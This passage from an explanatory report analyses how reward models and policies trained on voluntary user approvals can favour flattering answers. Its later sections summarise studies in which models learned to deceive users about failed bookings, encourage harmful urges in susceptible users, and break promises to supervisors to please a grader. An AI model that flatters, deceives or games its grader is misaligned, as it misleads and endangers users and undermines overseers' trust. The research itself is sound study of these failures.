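Most requests to a chatbot are not about quarrels or conspiracies. Software alone made up about 40% of the December conversations, and a programmer whose code fails has an obvious reason to press thumbs-down. A thumbs-down on the paper-review website described earlier also usually indicated a real fault. A thumbs-up is probably weaker evidence, because users must notice a fault to disapprove of it but can approve without checking anything.

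Users may prefer agreeable answers simply because those answers are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three datasets of human choices between responses. A language model rated how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

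| Dataset | Who chose | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining themselves as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which the 2023 analysis also used, annotators favoured agreement much more when the user had a fact right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al.) also found small differences. Among responses to requests for advice in three other datasets, 38% of the preferred ones and 33% of the rejected ones offered emotional validation.

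Chatbot Arena is the exception, and it most resembles product feedback because its voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Their preference for agreement was stronger when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter than when they were right about a fact. It was also roughly twice as strong for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) as for low-stakes ones (7.8 points). The three datasets differ in their prompts and instructions as well as their voters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of judging answers to one's own prompts. But users who do so would have the most trouble noticing that an agreeable answer was wrong, and the most reason to welcome it.

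Even so, a chatbot's sycophancy doesn't necessarily come from users' approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had picked up most of their sycophancy earlier, from raw text and from imitating example responses. These models learned from published preference datasets, not from the votes of a live product's users, so the study didn't measure how much sycophancy such votes would have added.

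A company that trains on user feedback is therefore likely to start with a model that already agrees too readily. Users' votes will help correct this where they can spot the resulting errors, but in personal advice their votes may do little to correct it, or may reward it. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 both before and after reinforcement learning, and argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out.

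## What a reward model learns from approvals and silence

A reward model trained on a company's feedback log can rank responses wrongly even if the company cares only about whether users were satisfied, not whether they benefited. This is because the log reflects both how satisfied users were and how readily they give feedback. How these two factors combine depends on how the company turns the log into training data.

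### Approvals against silence

Suppose many users see the same response and a share m of them approve. A naive reward model gives the response a single score p, and its average loss is

−m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = m, so the model does best by predicting the approval rate. Real models rarely see the same response twice and have to pool similar ones, but the target is the same. If dissatisfied users never approve, the approval rate is r × e, so even a perfectly trained naive reward model learns

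score = r × e

Under the constant-propensity assumption, e, the chance that a satisfied user records approval, is the same for every response. If e is 0.02, a response that satisfies 80% of users scores 0.016 and one that satisfies 60% scores 0.012. Both scores greatly underestimate satisfaction, but their order is right, and dividing by 0.02 recovers r, the share of users satisfied. Bekker and Davis count this among the reasons the assumption is popular. Under this assumption, entering satisfied but silent users as 0s does not change the ideal ranking.

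The ranking can fail when e, the share of satisfied users who record approval, varies with style. For example, a plain answer might satisfy 80% of users, while a flattering answer to the same question satisfies 60%. If 1% of satisfied users record approval for the plain answer and 4% do for the flattering one, the approval rates among all users are 0.8% and 2.4%, so the flattering answer ranks higher even though it satisfies fewer users.

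- Plain answer: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008
- Flattering answer: 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024

The model scores the worse answer three times as high as the better one. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the ratio of its e (the probability that a satisfied user reacts) to the plain answer's e is larger than the ratio of the plain answer's r (the share of users it satisfies) to its own. Here the plain answer satisfies 1.33 times as many users, so the flattering one scores higher if its satisfied users are more than 1.33 times as likely to react.

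Good chatbots are more exposed to this problem than bad ones. If the two answers satisfied 98% and 96% of users, a difference of just over 2% in e would be enough to reverse their ranking. Satisfaction cannot exceed 100%, so r varies little among good responses, while e may still vary several-fold. Meta's training set of hearts and silence uses this design.

Some variation in e does not affect how responses are ranked. Bekker and Davis describe a case in which e rises with r, as when people are more likely to click on advertisements that interest them more. If users send hearts mainly for the responses they are most likely to enjoy, r × e rises faster than r but still ranks responses in the same order. This requires e to depend on r alone, so that two equally satisfying responses get equal numbers of hearts, whatever their tone.

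Variation between prompts, such as the higher copying rate that Wang and colleagues describe for factual answers, is also harmless in principle. If e depended only on the prompt, all candidate answers to one prompt would share the same e, and best-of-N selection would pick the right one. In practice, the model is trained on a log in which most prompts appear with a single response, which makes it hard to separate the prompt's effect on e from the response's. If factual answers often contain lists, the model may learn to associate lists with copying and then score them higher for all kinds of prompts.

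### Thumbs-up against thumbs-down

A company with two buttons can discard the silent responses and train a classifier on the votes alone, with thumbs-up as 1 and thumbs-down as 0. Of all the users who see a response, a share r × e press thumbs-up and a share (1 − r) × d press thumbs-down. The odds that a vote is positive are therefore

odds = (r × e) / ((1 − r) × d) = (r / (1 − r)) × (e / d)

This applies the earlier formula for a whole log to one response. The ranking is right as long as e/d is the same for every response. If a topic makes all users twice as likely to vote, e and d both double and the odds stay the same, but the score from a model trained on approvals against silence would double.

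The flattering answer still wins if its e/d is high enough. The odds of satisfaction are 4 for the plain answer (0.8/0.2) and 1.5 for the flattering one (0.6/0.4), so the order flips when the flattering answer's e/d is more than 2.67 times the plain answer's. Suppose that for the plain answer both e and d are 1%, so that 80% of its votes are positive. The result for the flattering answer, with e at 4%, depends on what its dissatisfied users do:

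| Dissatisfied users of the flattering answer who press thumbs-down (d) | Odds of a positive vote | Positive share of votes | Order of the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, as readily as its satisfied users vote | 1.5 | 60% | Right |
| 1%, the same as for the plain answer | 6 | 86% | Wrong |
| 0.5%, because a warm tone discourages complaints | 12 | 92% | Wrong |

If d is the same for both answers, this design tolerates more variation in e than training on silence does. If 98% of users are satisfied with one answer and 96% with the flattering one, the flattering answer scores higher only if its satisfied users are twice as likely to vote, compared with 2% more likely when training on silence. This design also leaves a much smaller training set, with few examples of the kinds of response that people rarely vote on.

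Training a reward model on responses judged one at a time, instead of in pairs, does not by itself reduce accuracy much. In an early experiment, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response in new pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. But annotators had judged every response and the researchers kept a random half, whereas users choose for themselves when to vote.

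### Class imbalance and selection bias

Feedback logs have two defects that are easy to confuse. Class imbalance means that one label is much rarer than the other. Selection bias here means that users are more likely to react to some responses than to others for reasons other than satisfaction. Engineers can correct class imbalance with simple arithmetic, but that correction has no effect on selection bias.

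Han and colleagues raised the share of responses with hearts from about 0.1% in Meta's data to 10% in the training set. This changes the ratio from one heart per 999 silent responses to one per 9, which multiplies the odds of a heart by 111 and adds 4.71 (ln 111) to the log-odds. Keeping every heart and a random 1 in 111 silent responses would have the same effect.

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the general rule. If a sampler keeps positives and negatives at different rates, then

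log-odds in the sample = log-odds in the full data + b

where b is the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. Every response receives the same b, so the ideal ranking cannot change. For the plain and flattering answers, resampling by a factor of 111 raises the scores from 0.008 and 0.024 to 0.47 and 0.73. The new scores look more like sensible estimates of satisfaction, but the worse answer is still ahead.

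Fithian and Hastie note that the same derivation holds when the sampling rates differ from one example to the next. Users who decide whether to vote are a sampler of this kind. Combining their choices with the company's resampling gives, for a classifier trained on thumbs,

log-odds of a positive vote = log(r / (1 − r)) + log(e / d) + b

The company can subtract b exactly because it chose b, but it does not know log(e/d), which varies between responses, so no single value of b can cancel it.

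Companies resample mainly to save computing time. When one class is very rare, most examples of the common class are redundant, and the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of rare examples. Resampling does not generally improve the ranking. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested such corrections on logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. The corrections did not help the models separate the two classes, and they made the predicted probabilities of the rarer outcome much too high.

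Inflated probabilities matter when a company adds the score to other rewards. The gap between the two example answers is 0.016 before resampling and 0.26 afterward, so the same difference in approval has about 16 times as much effect on the total. Subtracting b from the log-odds restores the original scale.

Resampling is also guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the model is flexible enough to fit the data. Fithian and Hastie invent a disease for which eating oatmeal raises the risk among people with a family history and lowers it among everyone else. Suppose a model allows oatmeal only one effect. Fitted to the whole population, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4, because nearly all the cases occur in people with a family history. Fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it estimates that oatmeal cuts the odds by more than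 half, because people without a family history have more influence on the result. A large language model is far more flexible, but it too has to generalise from limited data, so resampling may change what it learns. There is no reason to expect such changes to offset the effects of users' habits of reacting.

### Training the policy directly on votes

Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the feedback. Their implied reward, written h here, is the logarithm from the KL penalty, which rises as a response becomes more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, fits h to paired comparisons. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version for single responses marked desirable or undesirable, which is the form of thumbs data. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes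 how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

KTO gives each example a value:

- Desirable response: value = λ_D × σ(β(h − z₀))
- Undesirable response: value = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − h))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how quickly. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the policy has moved from the starting model overall. The loss is the average of λ − value, where λ is λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones. It falls as desirable responses become more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

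The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for class imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, setting λ_U to 1 gives a λ_D between 10 and 15.

A little algebra shows what the weights can and cannot do. Suppose a response has u thumbs-up and v thumbs-down. Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), its total contribution to the loss is a constant minus

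(λ_D × u − λ_U × v) × σ(β(h − z₀))

KTO treats z₀ as fixed when it computes each update, so training pushes a response's probability up if its weighted thumbs-up outnumber its weighted thumbs-down, and pushes it down otherwise. The weights set the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down at which the push changes direction. That ratio is the same for every response, so the weights cannot correct for some responses drawing votes more readily than others.

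Suppose 10,000 users see each of the two example answers, and d is 1% for both. Together the answers receive 320 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, so weights of λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 5.33 balance the classes. If everyone voted, there would be 14,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down, and the balancing λ_U would be 2.33.

| Who votes | Answer | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-down after weighting | Direction of the push |
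|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who choose to | Plain | 80 | 20 | 107 | Down |
| Users who choose to | Flattering | 240 | 40 | 213 | Up |
| Everyone | Plain | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,667 | Up |
| Everyone | Flattering | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,333 | Down |

Balanced weights push the policy towards the better answer when votes are complete, but towards the worse, flattering answer when votes are voluntary. At the other end of the recommended range, where the ratio is 1.5, KTO pushes both answers up, but it pushes the flattering one about 11 times as strongly.

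Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the weights by discarding up to 90% of the desirable examples before training a model with 7 billion parameters. They raised λ_D to about 13 to compensate, and the model still did better than the same model trained with DPO. This is good evidence that KTO can work with imbalanced data. But they discarded the examples at random, so the test contained no selection bias.

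KTO has some protection against bad labels. The function σ is nearly flat far from the reference point, so an example that strongly contradicts the policy has little influence, and Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that such examples may be mislabelled. This doesn't help with selection, because the 240 thumbs-up for the flattering answer came from users who really were satisfied, so those labels are correct, and the distortion comes from the people who did not vote.

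Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced BCO in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, applying an ordinary classifier's loss to h. They proved that this loss is always higher than DPO's, so reducing it also limits DPO's. The proof assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down come from the same mix of prompts. A chatbot that writes well and codes badly would break that assumption, because most of its thumbs-up would come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from coding prompts. BCO therefore gives more weight to a thumbs-down if its prompt resembles those that usually receive thumbs-up.

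This corrects for some selection, but only between prompts. Jung and colleagues assume that the mismatch between the two sets of votes depends only on the prompt. The plain and flattering answers respond to the same prompt, so BCO gives their thumbs-down the same weight, and the flattering answer still scores higher.

Later work has kept the class weights. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses KTO's two weights unchanged. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026), which limits how far each update can move the policy, recommends separate weights for imbalanced data.

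Other researchers have started to treat unreliable negatives as a separate problem. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that methods such as KTO and BCO assume negative labels are accurate. They train a model to imitate one person's writing, using that person's texts as positives and other people's as negatives. Some of these negatives are false because the two sets of texts share many good qualities. They handle the false negatives with a correction from positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, and the imbalance between positives and negatives with a separate adjustment to the reference point. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) adds a PU correction to DPO because a radiologist's report may leave out a finding that is present in the image.

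### Measuring the reward model

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is almost useless on such data. If 0.1% of responses receive a heart, a model that always predicts silence is 99.9% accurate, even though it cannot rank responses. The same model would be 90% accurate on a test set where 10% of responses received a heart.

A better measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen approved response scores higher than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Han and colleagues chose it because it does not depend on what share of the responses were approved.

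*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally a better metric than the area under the ROC curve when positives are rare, though many researchers prefer it. The precision-recall metric can unduly favour improvements for groups with more frequent positives. In feedback data, those groups would be the users and topics that already produce the most reactions.

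The AUROC still counts every silent response as a negative. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give the correction for constant propensity. If α is the share of silent responses that satisfied the user, then

AUROC against silence = α/2 + (1 − α) × true AUROC

When a response that got no feedback still satisfied its user, the model is comparing two satisfying responses, and it ranks the approved one higher half the time on average. If 80% of the responses without feedback satisfied their users (α = 0.8), even a model that perfectly separated satisfied from dissatisfied users would rank the approved response higher only 60% of the time.

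Han and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85 for their model of hearts. Under constant propensity, AUROC can be at most 1 − α/2, so a value of 0.85 would require that no more than 30% of silent responses satisfied the user. Either most of the Meta chatbot's responses that received no heart failed to satisfy the user, or hearts are not a random sample of satisfied reactions. The second explanation is much more likely, and it means that part of the 0.85 comes from predicting which people and conversations produce hearts.

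A low AUROC against silence would not matter much if the better of two models still scored higher. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that on average it does, but the proof also relies on constant propensity. Without constant propensity, the worse model can score higher. In a test set where half the responses are like the plain answer and half like the flattering one, a model that ranks the plain answers higher, in line with user satisfaction, would have an AUROC of 0.37 against silence, worse than guessing. A model with the opposite ranking would have an AUROC of 0.63. Measured against what users actually thought, the figures would be 0.62 and 0.38, so a company that chose its reward model by AUROC against silence would reject the better one.

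Developers can still learn from the log by reporting the AUROC with the approval rate and checking whether predicted approval rates match the actual ones after undoing any resampling. They can also calculate the AUROC separately for each type of conversation, since a model that only detects affectionate chats will score well overall but poorly within each type. None of these checks can separate r from e for two answers to the same prompt. That requires judgments from people who did not choose whether to respond, such as annotators who compare both answers or a random sample of users who all reply.

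## How optimisation enlarges a bias in the reward

A reward model that scores a flattering answer above a better plain one affects users only when a company uses it to train a model or select responses. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the company optimises for the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this relationship for an idealised form of RLHF in which training finds the best possible trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty.

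### Reweighting the starting model

Let s be a response's score, and let 1/t be the coefficient of the KL penalty. The number t is the tilt strength. A lighter penalty means a larger t. The best policy has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(t × s) / Z

Each response has a weight, exp(t × s), and Z is the average weight of the starting model's responses to that prompt. This kind of training makes responses with above-average weights more likely and the rest less likely. It only moves probability between responses that the starting model could already give.

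The plain and flattering answers from the previous section had approval rates of 0.8% and 2.4%. If the starting model gives the flattering answer 20% of the time and the company uses the logarithm of the approval rate as the reward, then at t = 1 the odds of the flattering answer triple from 0.25 to 0.75, and its share rises to 43%. At t = 3, the odds triple three times, to 6.75, and the share rises to 87%.

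| Tilt strength | Share of flattering answers | Responses that draw approval | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 20% | 1.1% | 76% |
| 1 | 43% | 1.5% | 71% |
| 3 | 87% | 2.2% | 63% |

The approval rate nearly doubles while the share of satisfied users falls by 13 percentage points, so a company that tracked only the approval rate would think the training had worked.

At t = 1, the policy gives the two answers in the same proportions as they appear in the log's approved responses. A company that skipped the reward model and trained its chatbot to imitate approved responses would therefore also get 43% flattering answers, if the imitation were perfect.

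Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for any behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief:

change in frequency = covariance(behaviour, weight) / Z

The covariance is positive if responses that show the behaviour have higher weights on average than responses that don't. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the rule becomes

change in frequency = f × (1 − f) × (W₁ − W₀) / Z

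Here f is the behaviour's starting frequency, W₁ is the average weight of responses that show it, and W₀ is the average weight of the others. At t = 1, each weight in the example is the approval rate. The behaviour's frequency rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.024 − 0.008) / 0.0112, or 23 percentage points, from 20% to 43%.

The factor f × (1 − f) is close to zero if the starting model almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little agreement to amplify if the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

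Real training algorithms only approximate the ideal policy. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers some evidence that covariance with the reward predicts how they change a model. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarded only correct answers, and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that correlated positively with the reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. These changes levelled off after three to five of the 20 training steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving.

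### Weak optimisation, strong optimisation and best-of-N

When t is small, exp(t × s) is close to 1 + t × s, and the rule simplifies to

change in frequency ≈ t × f × (1 − f) × (mean score with the behaviour − mean score without it)

The sign of the change then depends only on the gap between two average scores, which a company can measure before it trains anything. In the example, the gap is log 3, or 1.10. At t = 0.1, the approximation predicts a rise of 1.8 percentage points, which matches the exact answer. At t = 1, it predicts a share of 38%, but the exact share is 43%.

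At higher tilt strengths, the approximation can even get the direction of the change wrong, because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, and the following example is similar. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time. Every correction scores 1. Agreeing replies score 0, except for 1% of them that score 5. Corrections score 0.95 higher on average, so a test of average scores would not detect a problem with this reward model. At t = 0.5, agreement falls from 50% to 40%, but at t = 2 it rises to 97%, because the few agreeing replies that score 5 now receive most of the weight.

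Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores. Let U be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in frequency = N × covariance(behaviour, U^(N−1))

As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the top-scoring responses, so the outcome depends increasingly on which behaviour is common among those. In the example, a plain answer is selected only if all N candidates are plain, so best-of-4 produces flattering answers 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. If the company trained the policy to imitate the selected answers and then repeated the process, the share of flattering answers would rise from 59% to 97% in the second round, though a KL penalty would slow the increase.

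### Why the scale of the reward matters

The log of the approval rate is only one way to turn approvals into a reward. A company could also use the predicted approval rate itself, either as it stands in the log or after resampling, or the log-odds of approval. All four rank the two answers in the same order, but they lead to very different policies:

| Reward | Gap between the two answers | Flattering share at t = 1 | Flattering share at t = 3 | Flattering share with best-of-4 |
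|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the log | 0.016 | 20% | 21% | 59% |
| Approval rate after resampling | 0.26 | 24% | 35% | 59% |
| Log of the approval rate | 1.10 | 43% | 87% | 59% |
| Log-odds of approval | 1.11 | 43% | 88% | 59% |

With the raw approval rate, the policy hardly moves, because the two scores differ by less than 0.02. But if an engineer divides the raw scores by their standard deviation across the starting model's responses, which is 0.0064, the gap becomes 2.5 and the flattering share at t = 1 rises to 75%. A small gap gives no protection under best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring response however small its lead. In practice, errors in the reward model would sometimes reverse a very small lead.

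As with resampling, the scale changes how much approval counts against other rewards. Suppose a second reward, for accuracy, scores the plain answer 0.3 higher than the flattering one. At t = 1, adding this reward to the raw approval rate reduces the flattering share from 20% to 16%, but the share rises to 36% if the reward is added to the log of the approval rate instead. A company therefore can't judge the influence of user feedback from its weight in the total reward unless it also knows how widely each component's scores vary.

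### How biased judgments create the gap

Optimisation enlarges a gap that is already in the reward. For reward models trained on pairs, Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons in which one response agrees with the user's belief and the other corrects it. They average, over these pairs, the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward. A positive average therefore predicts that weak optimisation will make the policy more sycophantic.

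The average log-odds can be negative even if annotators usually prefer agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, because the tenth pair contributes −4.6 and the other nine contribute only 0.41 each.

Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but Shapira and colleagues show that a large enough bias still produces a gap. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model misses them by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 is enough. A log-odds of 0.22 corresponds to preferring agreement about 56% of the time.

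Approvals can also create a gap through unequal propensity, even when users prefer the plain answer. With the log of the approval rate as the reward, the gap in the example splits into a part from satisfaction and a part from propensity:

gap = log(0.6 / 0.8) + log(0.04 / 0.01) = −0.29 + 1.39 = 1.10

When annotators have to choose between two responses, the second part doesn't arise, so a gap in favour of agreement appears only if they prefer agreement.

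Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses. That person is more likely to share a misconception in the prompt and to reward a response for matching it. Users who rate a chatbot's answers have nearly always written the prompt themselves. The researchers didn't test the conjecture, but it fits the earlier finding that voters on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement more than annotators did when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

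### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur using about 8,300 prompts from SycophancyEval, a public test built on factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but adds that they are "really not sure". In others, the user challenges the chatbot's first reply and asks whether it is certain. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They then scored all the responses with three public reward models, which had between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters and had learned from human comparisons.

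The three reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40%. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged a first reply.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the first test had found a gap in favour of agreement and fell on the others. A gap measured on one model's responses therefore predicted the direction of change in another's. They also found that a public model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it was trained from, but they had not trained it themselves, so this comparison doesn't show that a gap in its reward was the cause.

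The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the first test. They produced the two sets of responses by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and these instructions also change the tone. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect a preference for encouraging language rather than for agreement. The distinction matters less for product feedback, where users may approve of a response because its tone is encouraging.

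### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the gap by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy that is no more sycophantic than the starting model and otherwise stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce. Exactly one policy meets this description, and the penalty that leads to it is

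λ = log(W₁ / W₀) / t

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the detector treated flattery as the behaviour to penalise, the example would need a penalty of 1.10, which would return the flattering answer to its original 20%.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. A single penalty for all prompts is more practical, but it only prevents agreement from increasing on average, so agreement could still grow on some topics if it shrank on others. Papadatos and Freedman had already used a similar penalty to reduce sycophancy in several open models in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They detected sycophancy with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the reward model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their formula preserves more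 of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty.

The method requires identifying which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. This is feasible for trivia questions with an answer key, but much harder when a user describes a quarrel and wants to hear that their sister was wrong, because nobody outside the family knows the truth. Users also imply beliefs without stating them, and a neutral reply can look like mild endorsement. Any detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

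Even with a perfect detector, the penalty would leave the starting model's sycophancy in place, because it only stops training from adding more. It would also not prevent flattery that involves no false belief, such as warm praise for a mediocre poem.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when training continues on feedback that rewards harmful replies. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies as positive or negative. The researchers designed four situations in which bad behaviour would earn good ratings.

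| Situation | Why bad behaviour earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wanted support for a harmful urge | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | The user could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who made the harmful choice enjoyed it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
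| Political questions | The user liked agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The starting model had been through safety training and rarely behaved this way in most settings. It sometimes did in the advice setting, and it was already sycophantic in the political one. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

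Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while treating everyone else properly. It identified them from background details in the conversation, and the result held when those details did not describe the users as gullible.

The reweighting formula helps to explain this because it applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves. If encouragement raises the reward for one kind of user and lowers it for another, the best policy encourages the first and not the second, however small the first group is. Training can produce this behaviour without any plan to exploit users, as long as there are enough examples to tell the two groups apart.

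Two kinds of mitigation had limited success:

- **Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed in human judgments about helpful and harmless responses, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.
- **Filtering the conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, and the model instead steered users away from booking at all, which the filter was less able to catch.

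The filter failed in the way one would expect of an imperfect agreement detector, because removing the conversations it recognises leaves the reward for the others unchanged. The public tests were not a reliable safeguard either. They often showed no change in the harmful models, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference from the starting model.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose when harmful responses would be rewarded. They call the set-up for risky advice unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real people reward such responses. But the simulated users gave negative ratings freely, so the model learned to give harmful responses because these users approved of them, not because disapproval was missing.

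### Learning what the grader rewards

Training could also teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and do that, whatever the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend.

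Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research measured how reward-seeking a model is by changing what it believed. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy to believe that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. The more the two copies' behaviour differs in the direction of what each believes the grader wants, the more reward-seeking the model is.

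They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that left out safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
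| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the grader more in conflicts with users, developers or the law, while their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Training a model to cheat on coding tests had a stronger effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

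All of these tests involved coding, and the training did not focus on user approval. Nobody has shown that a chatbot trained on thumbs-up votes learns to reason about what earns them. If a chatbot did learn this, adding the missing negative examples might not be enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising such a model's mistakes may only teach it more about what the grader wants in those situations.

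### Sycophancy without biased approval

Even if a chatbot becomes more sycophantic after training on user feedback, the feedback may not be the main reason. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three families of open models was present before preference training. In one of them, OLMo 3, a later stage had the largest effect on agreement with users' opinions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, added 11.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 from preference training.

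Yang and colleagues also found that imitation training used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. In every model family, the four datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy came from the imitation stage. But other chatbots, already trained on human preferences, had written many of those examples, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human approval.

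People disagree about where sycophancy starts partly because they use the word for both leaning towards a suggested answer and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Every model trained only on raw text already leaned towards an answer that the prompt suggested, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. These models mostly kept their correct answers when the user objected, but every model with further training gave in more often, including those that had only imitated examples. Preference training then made models give in more often in one lineage and less often in another.

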